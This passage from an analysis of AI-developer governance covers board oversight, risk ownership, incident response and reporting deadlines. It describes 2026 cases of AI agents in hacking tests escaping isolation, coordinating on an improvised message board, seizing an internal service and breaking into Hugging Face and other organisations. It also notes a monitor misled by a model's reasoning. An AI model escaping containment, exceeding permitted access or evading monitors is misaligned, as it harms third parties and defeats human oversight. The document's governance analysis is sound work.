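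The Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator, supervised Boeing closely, but this did not protect the directors. As in the Blue Bell case, the company's compliance with a regulator's rules did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. Directors of an AI developer should expect the same answer if they point out that the company filed its framework with the AI Office.

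The directors settled the case before trial, in November 2021, for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. No court decided whether a better board would have prevented the crashes. A safety committee that received only favourable reports might have missed the same warnings, but someone on it would at least have had the job of asking for other reports.

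The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic have some written role in overseeing AI risk, so it would be hard to accuse either company of having no oversight system. Shareholders would be more likely to argue that directors ignored red flags. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, so directors of the companies involved can hardly claim they had no warning. They should be able to show what they asked for afterwards and whether it happened.

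It is uncertain how far the courts would enforce this duty. They have been more willing to do so when a company broke the law than when it took a bad business risk, and in 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a similar claim against Citigroup's directors over mortgage losses. The AI Act and California's SB 53 make such claims somewhat easier because they turn parts of AI safety into legal obligations. Even so, the law sets a very low minimum. A committee that meets on schedule and keeps good minutes would probably satisfy it, even if it asks weak questions.

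### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board's statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal lost their seats.

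Much of the evidence about what the directors were not told comes from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* names the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

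Senior executives had similar complaints. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His decision to confide in Toner started the process. The board had therefore depended on a worried colleague to speak up, much as Boeing's directors had depended on executives to speak up, though those executives chose not to.

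Altman disputes this account. Under oath, he rejected the testimony that he was dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal and said that the board "asked me to come back the next morning", the Daily Journal reported. Several people on the other side had interests of their own. Musk owned a competitor, Murati now runs another, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). However, the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman was candid with the board.

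The law firm WilmerHale had already reviewed the dismissal, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. In its summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the board had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond.

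Both sides can find support in this, but readers cannot check it because OpenAI published only a summary of the review (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). The review was also less independent than it might have been, because OpenAI chose Bret Taylor and Larry Summers to oversee it, and both had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back (OpenAI, 2023).

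The finding about product safety seems to conflict with the reports of skipped safety reviews. One explanation is that the directors were concerned less about the danger of a particular model than about not being told the truth about it. The difference matters little for oversight, because a board that cannot rely on the chief executive's reports cannot supervise safety, even if every model released so far has been harmless. Schizer, asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and lied about it, similarly said that the board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

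### Why the dismissal did not last

The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in people who could leave. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief executive publicly backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, tried to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her too. Even Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return, and later said he did so to save the company from destruction. Murati still believes that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman hadn't returned.

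Some trial witnesses blamed the board's failure on bad legal advice, but experts consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The board's defenders can plausibly reply that a slower process would have given Altman time to gather the same support before the vote. But because the board acted in secret, staff had only one vague sentence about candour to weigh against their loyalty and their jobs. If outside lawyers had documented specific false statements beforehand, some employees and investors might have hesitated to back him. WilmerHale's review took three months, though, and the directors could hardly have hidden such a long inquiry from their chief executive.

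### What a board needs to know and to act

A board needs sources of information that the chief executive does not control, such as direct contact with the risk officer and the auditors, and reports from staff. OpenAI added an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors after the crisis, which helps if complaints about the chief executive reach a director without passing through management.

Raw records are even harder to filter than what people say. If a committee's staff could compare the list of deployed models with the list of completed safety reviews, they would notice any model deployed without a completed review, even if nobody reported it. The independent directors due to check compliance with the White House accord by the end of January 2027 could begin with a comparison like this.

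Directors need measures stronger than asking a question but milder than dismissing the chief executive. They could delay a release, order a retest by outsiders, withhold a bonus, or require that certain decisions come to the committee first. A three-week delay is unlikely to make hundreds of employees resign, so executives have reason to believe that the board would impose one. If OpenAI's directors had used such measures earlier in 2023, they might have found out whether Altman would accept supervision before they had to put the whole company at risk. But the measures might also have failed, because a chief executive who withholds information can evade small restrictions too.

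The board still has to be able to dismiss the chief executive, because the smaller measures lose their force without the threat of dismissal. The OECD treats succession planning as part of the board's job. For an AI developer, the plan should include a successor who has agreed to serve and accepts the reasons for the change, which Murati evidently did not. The directors also need a written record of the evidence and an explanation they can give to staff on the first day. They should know how the largest investors and suppliers of computing power are likely to react, even if the directors cannot consult them in advance.

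Preparation would not help a board if nearly all the staff preferred to follow the chief executive to another company. A regulator has an advantage in that situation. If OpenAI's employees had moved to Microsoft, the board would have lost its authority over them, but under today's AI Act, Microsoft would take on the same duties as OpenAI as soon as it put their next model on the European market.

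## Who owns the risk, and who runs the response to a serious incident?

The executive who owns the risk must carry out any delay or retest the board orders, and also manages the response to a serious incident. A company with capable staff and working alarms can still respond badly. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, for example, the leaders who could stop the work did not know what some of their colleagues had already seen.

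### The Code's test for an owner

To meet the list in Measure 8.1, a company must give ownership of systemic risk to suitable executives who run research, product development or another core activity that may give rise to it. Those executives must also "have assigned" lower-level responsibilities to their operational managers, so, read literally, the list excludes a head of research who kept every decision.

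Several executives may share ownership of the risk. A developer with both a head of research and a head of product, for example, has to decide how to divide it between them. It is probably simpler for each executive to own the risk from whatever models their own staff are running than to divide ownership at a model's release, because companies also test released models and use unreleased ones for everyday work.

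The owner of a risk should be the person who can change the activity that creates it, because most ways of reducing a risk are changes to the activity. These include cutting off a test from the internet, moving engineers to a safeguard and postponing a training run. Only the executive who controls the staff, the computing power and the schedule can order such changes without asking permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A safety team could have recommended these steps, but someone with authority over research had to order them.

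If a safety team "owns" a risk that it has no power to stop, its requests compete with the research division's deadlines. Researchers may also stop looking for dangers because that is someone else's job. And an executive can ignore the team's warning without breaking any rule.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem. Anthropic's staff build practice tasks, called environments, on which models learn by trial and error. By spring 2026 they were building environments faster than the company could vet them, and some faulty ones reached training. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and asked the environments' owners to test and repair them. Each repaired environment then had to pass a new review before anyone could train on it again. The reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. This division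 of work is close to the Code's, with the builder responsible for the repair and someone else for checking it.

One objection to having the head of research own the risk is that they want the model finished and so will manage the risk poorly. A power to stop a run seems a better safeguard than a permanent safety team veto, which would in effect make that team the owner. Whoever is on call may stop a run at once, and the owner decides what happens next. If the chief risk officer disagrees with the owner, the officer's written opinion goes to the board's risk committee.

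### One risk, from the executive to the on-call engineer

Consider the risk that a model escapes from a test of its hacking ability and attacks a real organisation. At an invented developer, the head of research might divide it like this:

| Holder | What they answer for | What they can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research | The whole risk, and the response if it happens | Stop any training or testing; refuse the remaining risk |
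| Director of model testing | All tests of dangerous capabilities, including those at outside partners | Suspend a type of test; withdraw a model from a partner |
| Manager of hacking tests | The design of each test and its written limits | Change or cancel a test |
| Head of research infrastructure | The isolated environments and the services that teams share | Disconnect a service |
| On-call engineer | Answering alerts properly during a shift | Stop a run immediately |

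Each level also needs a written limit on what it can approve alone. The manager might approve a routine test, but need the director's agreement for a test with internet access and the head of research's agreement for the first test of a model stronger than any before it. The engineer is responsible for a task, while the other four are accountable for results in their own areas.

The infrastructure post is easy to forget because the lower-level owners in the Code's examples are responsible for research domains and products. At OpenAI, the warning signs of 2026 appeared first in training runs and later in hacking tests, connected by an internal software service that both used. If a company divides ownership only by research field, managers may each see one odd event without anyone noticing the pattern.

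### The steps of a response

The Code lets the company decide who takes each step of the response. A workable allocation would be:

| Step | The decision | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Does this need attention? | The on-call engineer, or any employee who notices something |
| Escalate | How severe is it, and who must know? | A duty incident manager, following written triggers |
| Stop | Should the work pause now? | The on-call engineer for one run; the owner for anything wider |
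| Investigate | What happened, and how far did it spread? | An incident lead from outside the affected team |
| Notify | Who must hear about it, and when? | The owner, on the general counsel's advice |
| Fix | Which repairs are needed? | The manager of the affected activity |
| Approve restart | Is it safe to resume, and on what conditions? | The owner, after the chief risk officer's written opinion |

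Companies should use more than automatic alarms to detect incidents. OpenAI lists reports from employees, users, regulators and the press among the sources for its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The Code also has companies review police reports, social media and incident databases, and tell outsiders how to report a problem directly.

Escalation needs written triggers because the first person to notice something often cannot tell how much it matters. It also needs one entry point, because an incident can fall under more than one response plan. OpenAI has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an AI agent that breaks into a computer system falls under both. The security staff may treat it as an ordinary intrusion, and the safety staff may never hear of it.

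The power to stop should sit low in the organisation, since waiting usually costs more than a false alarm. Suppose that pausing a test costs $20,000 and that a real escape would cost $5 million. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above:

20,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 0.004, or 0.4%

Given these hypothetical costs, an engineer should pause the test even if only one alert in 250 is real. Interrupting a large training run costs far more, so an alert has to be more likely to be real to justify a pause. The owner should set that threshold in advance.

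Investigators depend on records kept before the incident. According to the Code's recitals, information about the events leading to an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company learns of the harm.

Approving the restart is the step companies are most likely to rush. When an ordinary computer service fails, the engineers' job is to get it working again quickly. After an incident with an AI agent, repairing the service addresses only how the agent got through. The owner still has to ask why the agent tried to get through, and whether it would try again by another route.

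### Deadlines for telling the authorities

A company that signs the Code must send its first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where relevant, within a period that depends on the harm. American state laws set their own deadlines.

| Rule | Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
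| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| The Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

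A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because an attack can still be spreading, and an early report gives other organisations time to defend themselves.

Under the Code, the time limit for the first report starts when the company becomes aware, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, what the company is doing, and what it recommends that authorities do. The root cause analysis can come later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances, and its signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

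It is difficult to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer suspects on Monday that a model attacked somebody and the general counsel hears about it on Thursday, most of a five-day period has gone. The incident log should therefore record when any employee first suspected the model's involvement, and the lawyers should count the five days from then.

California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers certain cases of death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report an attack that exposes another company's data to the EU within five days, but not have to report it to California.

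### OpenAI and Hugging Face: who knew and who could act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report gives a fairly detailed account of who noticed what beforehand.

In late May, an internal team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board that agents had improvised. It is unclear from the report whether the team told anyone else. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the same message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. By then they had most of the important facts, but they may have discounted them because a hacking test is supposed to look like hacking, though OpenAI doesn't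 give their reasons.

The agents' activity then overloaded the internal software service, which failed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, even though the on-call staff had investigated it eight days earlier. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

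Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on 19 July led responders to stop the tests, and on 20 July they found evidence linking the tests to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

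About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert that stopped the tests. The team in May had information, but apparently no clear duty to pass it to anyone who could act. The on-call staff in June could at least have recommended a stop. The leaders in July had the authority to act but lacked the information. Sabin (2026) concludes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs contributed to the incident.

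OpenAI adds that some signals look clearer in hindsight. That is a fair defence of the team in May, which saw some strange behaviour among a very large number of runs. It is less convincing for 5 July, when responders had already confirmed that the company's own agents had taken over one of its systems. Better escalation might not have prevented the attack, because fully informed leaders could still have decided that the repairs made it safe to continue. But the restart on 7 July was the last point at which OpenAI could have prevented it by giving up only a few days of testing. OpenAI's account does not name the person who approved the restart.

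The evidence for the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI, because the outside review by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July. More evidence may come out through state attorneys general. Sabin reports that Alabama's has subpoenaed the company and that others have asked it to preserve internal documents.

Stopping the work also took longer than deciding to stop. Responders ended the active tests soon after the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July they had reportedly shut down everything using the family of unreleased models involved. But on 29 July they found one more version still running. An owner who can order a stop also needs an up-to-date list of where each model runs, or responders will miss some of them.

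### The five-day deadline, counted from 20 July

Suppose the Code's deadlines had applied in full. This is hypothetical because the Commission could not enforce the AI Act until 2 August and lawyers dispute whether the rules cover a model that never left the company.

OpenAI had good reason to suspect on Monday 20 July that its agents were involved. An attack on another company's systems is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report would have been due by Saturday 25 July, and a careful company would have sent it on Friday. By then, OpenAI knew enough to identify Hugging Face as a victim, name the models, give approximate dates and describe its response. The Code lets a company record what it does not yet know, so an unfinished investigation would not have excused a late report.

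If OpenAI had filed on 25 July, its first update would have been due by 22 August, four days before the company published its technical report. The final report's due date depends on when the incident counts as resolved. If that was 29 July, when responders shut down the last version of the model, the report would have been due by 27 September. A company could postpone the final report by treating the incident as unresolved, but it would have to keep sending updates every four weeks.

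The reporting period could arguably have started earlier. If the takeover of OpenAI's own software service counted as a serious breach, the period would have started on 5 July and ended on 10 July, the day before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI could reasonably have answered that the harm was still internal and no report was due. Filing a report would not by itself have stopped the tests, but whoever wrote it would have had to set out the chain of events, and would probably have spoken to the staff who had been following the message board.

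### OpenAI's new rules for stopping and restarting

OpenAI announced its main organisational changes on 26 August. It is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will set out which behaviour staff must escalate at each level of severity and which teams must take part in the response. It will also establish who may pause or end the work, isolate systems, impose containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. In June and July, it was unclear who was responsible for these decisions. Much of the procedure was still only planned in August, and OpenAI listed the decisions without naming the posts that would be responsible for them.

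The most concrete change is a time limit for severe alerts. Automated monitors now read the reasoning that models write as they work (the chain of thought) and the actions they take. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test.

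The second half-hour matters more because, under the new rule, a test can continue only after somebody shows that the alarm is false. In June, somebody had to make the case for stopping the test. The responders on 27 June could not have shown that the alarm was false, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have helped, but the June test continued even after an alarm went off, so an earlier alarm without the new rule might have changed little.

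The rule still has weak points. It applies only to the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still working out how to grade severity. The safety, security and research teams are also supposed to pause the work together, but the rule doesn't name one person who must do it, so each team could wait for another. The company is building a system that would end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, but this wouldn't resolve a disagreement between the teams.

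Responders can also wrongly dismiss a real alarm as false. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed faulty training environments that the automatic checks had correctly flagged. Anthropic also found that one set of its new monitors would have missed its most worrying incident of the year, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Staff under pressure to keep a test running could make the same mistake. The chief risk officer's team should regularly re-examine a sample of dismissed alarms, and OpenAI could easily add this to its procedure.

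### How Anthropic handled its incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on Thursday 23 July. That day it found signs that models had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday it had identified three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company tried to notify all three organisations the following Monday but initially reached only two. Anthropic published this account on 30 July.

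Anthropic moved quickly once it started looking, and it stopped the tests before it knew what had happened. It was much worse at detecting the incidents. The earliest of the three dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

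| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First known warning or incident | Late May 2026 | January 2026 |
| What led to the discovery | Its own security alert on 19 July | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| From identifying the incident to telling the victims | Same day | Three days for the first three incidents |
| From identifying the incident to telling the public | One day | Six days for the first three incidents |
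| Why the work had continued | Staff saw signs and did not stop the tests | No sign that anyone had noticed |

If the Code's five-day deadline had run from 24 July, Anthropic's first report would have been due on 29 July, the day before its public account. For the January incident, the five days would have started only in August. Because the deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, a company that monitors its tests poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. The Code also requires companies to look for incidents, which is meant to correct this, but the AI Office will find it much easier to prove that a report was late than that a company failed to search properly.

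Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. It attributed the early error partly to its wish to disclose quickly. This supports the Code's approach, in which companies report the facts within days and the root cause later, since Anthropic could have published the same facts on 30 July and left the cause open.

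OpenAI and Anthropic now differ on whether a person checks a severe alert before the work stops. OpenAI gives people half an hour to rule out a false alarm before they pause the work. Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and then alerts a human. Stopping first is safer when an agent can do damage in minutes, and a single test costs little to rerun. It suits long training runs less well, because frequent false alarms would be expensive and might lead staff to look for ways to switch the monitor off. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases too.

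Unlike the Hugging Face case, Anthropic's incidents also raise a question of ownership, because an outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. A misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access open when Anthropic believed it was closed, and each could assume that the other had checked. Anthropic treated the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right approach for an owner, since Anthropic had chosen the partner and supplied models without their usual safeguards.

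Ownership was harder to apply when a government body ran the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Only AISI could stop those runs, because they took place on its systems.

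Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check before each test that the environment is properly isolated. It has also asked them to commit to using a monitor that stops the test and alerts a person if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. Anthropic cannot supervise every partner's staff, but it decides who receives the model. The executive who owns the risk should therefore be prepared to refuse any tester that does not accept these terms.

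## Who supports and monitors the work without running the business that creates the risk?

The executive who owns the risk can stop a test or refuse a launch, and somebody of similar rank has to check how well they use that power. Banks give this job to a chief risk officer. AI developers have found it harder to assign, because the people who know enough to do it usually work in research. OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026.

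### What the Code asks for

To meet the list in Measure 8.1, a company must assign support and monitoring, including risk assessments, to at least one executive who does not run research or product development. The Code's examples are a chief risk officer and a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework".

The test covers one executive's rank and other duties. Samwald and colleagues did not specify who the executive reports to or what happens if the risk owner ignores the executive's findings, so a company could pass even if nobody listened to its chief risk officer.

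The softer wording for smaller companies mentions neither risk assessments nor the ban on running research. A small developer might therefore give the job to its head of operations for one day a week. That person could check whether the tests took place, but the research team would probably assess its own risks.

### The work from week to week

A chief risk officer's staff write the methods that every team uses to measure risk. Without common methods, one team may test a model for an afternoon and another for a month, and both report finding nothing. The staff also propose, for the board's approval, the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

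Thresholds work best with an early warning. Suppose that the threshold on a hacking test is 60 points, that each month's models score about 4 points higher than the last, and that the safeguards for that level take three months to build. The warning should come at:

60 − (4 × 3) = 48 points

In practice it should come a little earlier, because test scores are imprecise.

A risk assessment under the Code has five parts. Staff gather background information, such as research papers and records of past incidents. They test the model, work out how its abilities could lead to harm, estimate how likely and severe that harm is, and monitor the model once it is on the market. Between full assessments, they run lighter, often automated tests at points set in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. The owner decides whether the risk is acceptable.

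Assessments also go out of date. A company must normally send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also update a report if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident, a new tool for the model to use, or a better way of testing it. The researchers who finished a model have probably moved on to the next one, so the risk officer's staff are better placed to notice when a report needs updating.

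The job also includes keeping a list of promised fixes. Each entry needs a named person, a date and evidence that would show the fix works, and the person who made the fix should not be able to close the entry. OpenAI's promises after the Hugging Face attack would fill a long list, and the company still had to decide how to grade the severity of alerts. Under the Code, a company that finds a risk that it will depart from its own safety framework again must write a plan to prevent it, and somebody has to check that the plan is carried out.

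The officer challenges the owners in writing, so the board can later see what each side knew at the time. Reports to the board's risk committee should include unresolved disagreements and overdue fixes, and the owners should be able to reply to these reports but not edit them.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a job much like this one. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the head of preparedness would develop threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to harm), test capabilities, set thresholds, and decide when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. The post had been without a permanent holder since an earlier head moved to recruiting that year. The duties fit the Code's description well, but the rank probably doesn't, because the job was inside the Safety Systems department rather than at the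 top of the company.

### Helping a team and judging it

Support and monitoring can interfere with each other. Engineers who want help with a safeguard have to show unfinished work and admit what they don't understand. If every admission ends up in a report to the board, they will ask for help later or not at all. Support can also weaken monitoring, because an adviser who has spent weeks on a safeguard will want it to pass.

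Helping engineers improve a safeguard can also make its test results misleading. Suppose the risk officer's staff give engineers 200 dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and the engineers improve the safeguard until the model refuses 98% of them. The staff then try 200 similar requests that they had kept back, and the model refuses only 80%. The engineers had partly tailored the safeguard to the examples they were given instead of fixing the underlying weakness. The 80% figure is a better guide to performance after release, and it means that ten times as many dangerous requests get through as the first result suggested (20% rather than 2%).

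A large developer can divide the officer's staff into advisers, who help the engineers, and reviewers, who keep their own tests and write the opinion on the finished safeguard. The reviewers should write down the pass criteria before the advisers start work. Engineers could consult the advisers in confidence, but any result above a threshold would go on record immediately. Both groups still work for the same officer, who may be reluctant to tell the board that the advisers' safeguard failed. A company with three risk staff can't divide them this way and would do better to pay an outside evaluator for the final test.

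### Advice, a veto or an appeal

Commitment 8 doesn't mention a veto or a right of appeal, so each company has to decide what happens when the chief risk officer and the owner disagree about a launch.

| The officer's power | What happens when they disagree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The owner decides | The owner can ignore the officer |
| Veto | The launch stops until the officer agrees | The officer becomes a second owner of the risk |
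| Appeal | The launch waits while the board's risk committee decides | The committee may lack the time or knowledge to decide well |

An advisory role keeps accountability clear, and it may be enough if risk owners know that the board will later read the advice they overruled. This later review is a weaker safeguard for systemic risk than for ordinary business risk, because a launch can do irreversible harm before the board reads the advice.

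A veto works even if the board isn't paying attention. However, it lets the head of research propose a risky launch and leave the officer to refuse it. Once the officer has approved a launch, both of them have a reason to defend it. An officer who blocks a popular product will also come under pressure to approve the next one, and may start saving the veto for extreme cases.

Letting the officer appeal to the committee is probably the best choice for most launches, but only if the launch waits for the committee's decision. Otherwise, the officer is only giving advice. The officer must also be able to reach the committee without the chief executive's permission. A time limit of perhaps five working days would prevent an appeal from becoming a veto by delay, although the committee could extend the limit to order a new test.

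The number of appeals is also informative. A committee can properly examine three disputed launches a year. If it receives twenty, the thresholds are probably too vague or the two executives can no longer work together. If it receives none for several years, the directors should ask whether the officer is challenging anyone.

### What studies of banks found

Two studies of American banks in the financial crisis tested whether a strong chief risk officer goes with better results. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed bank holding companies that held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they combined six measures into an index of how strong and independent risk management was:

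- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower "tail risk" in 2007 and 2008. A bank's tail risk is the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 or 13 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. The higher-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns.

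Having a chief risk officer can't by itself explain these differences. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and give them no real power, and their results suggest that not all banks do this.

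Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint stronger risk officers, which could explain the result even if the officers don't reduce risk. There is some evidence for this. Banks that suffered badly in Russia's 1998 financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which suggests a lasting difference in attitude. Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for lasting differences by comparing each bank with itself over time, and banks still had lower tail risk after years in which their index was higher. A bank's attitude can also change, and it may then cut its risks and promote its risk officer together. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, but the researchers considered the two explanations very difficult to separate.

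Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked more closely at reporting lines. They compared the governance of up to 372 American banks in 2006, including many small ones, with the banks' share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than others, and banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most other measures of risk governance had no clear relationship with results, including whether the bank had a dedicated risk committee and whether the officer sat on the executive board, as was the case at only 49 of the 372 banks.

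This finding is awkward for the Code, which requires the monitor to be an executive but doesn't specify whom the monitor reports to. Rank may still matter, since it is part of Ellul and Yerramilli's index and an officer without it may never hear about a risky plan. But a company that wants more than the presumption should let its risk officer report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive.

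Later research also has trouble establishing cause and effect. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) reviews studies of how governance and risk management affect banks' risk-taking and performance. Like the two studies above, these studies compare banks that chose their own arrangements.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The mechanism carries over best from banks to AI developers. Bank traders can earn large bonuses from risks that cause losses only years later, and researchers at an AI developer can gain status and valuable shares from a launch whose harms may appear much later. In both cases, it should help to have somebody with enough standing to object.

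The measured results apply less well to AI companies, because both bank studies measured outcomes for the bank, such as share prices and profits. A cyberattack or an epidemic would mostly harm people outside the AI company and might hardly move its share price. An AI company's shareholders therefore have less reason than a bank's to want a strong risk officer. AI developers have also had good years for some time, and Aebi and colleagues pointed out that a strong officer can reduce returns in good years, when competitors with weaker controls earn more.

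Frontier AI also provides far less data than banking. Researchers could compare 72 banks over 16 years because every bank has bad trading days each year. There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, and comparing them in the same way would require waiting for enough catastrophes to occur, which would be unacceptable.

Finally, regulation can make appointing a risk officer a less reliable sign that a company is cautious. If cautious banks were the ones that chose strong risk officers, then a strong officer was a sign of caution even where the officer changed nothing. Once the Code rewards every developer for appointing one, careless companies will do it too. The AI Office would learn more from how often the officer objected and what happened next than from the officer's title.

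### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

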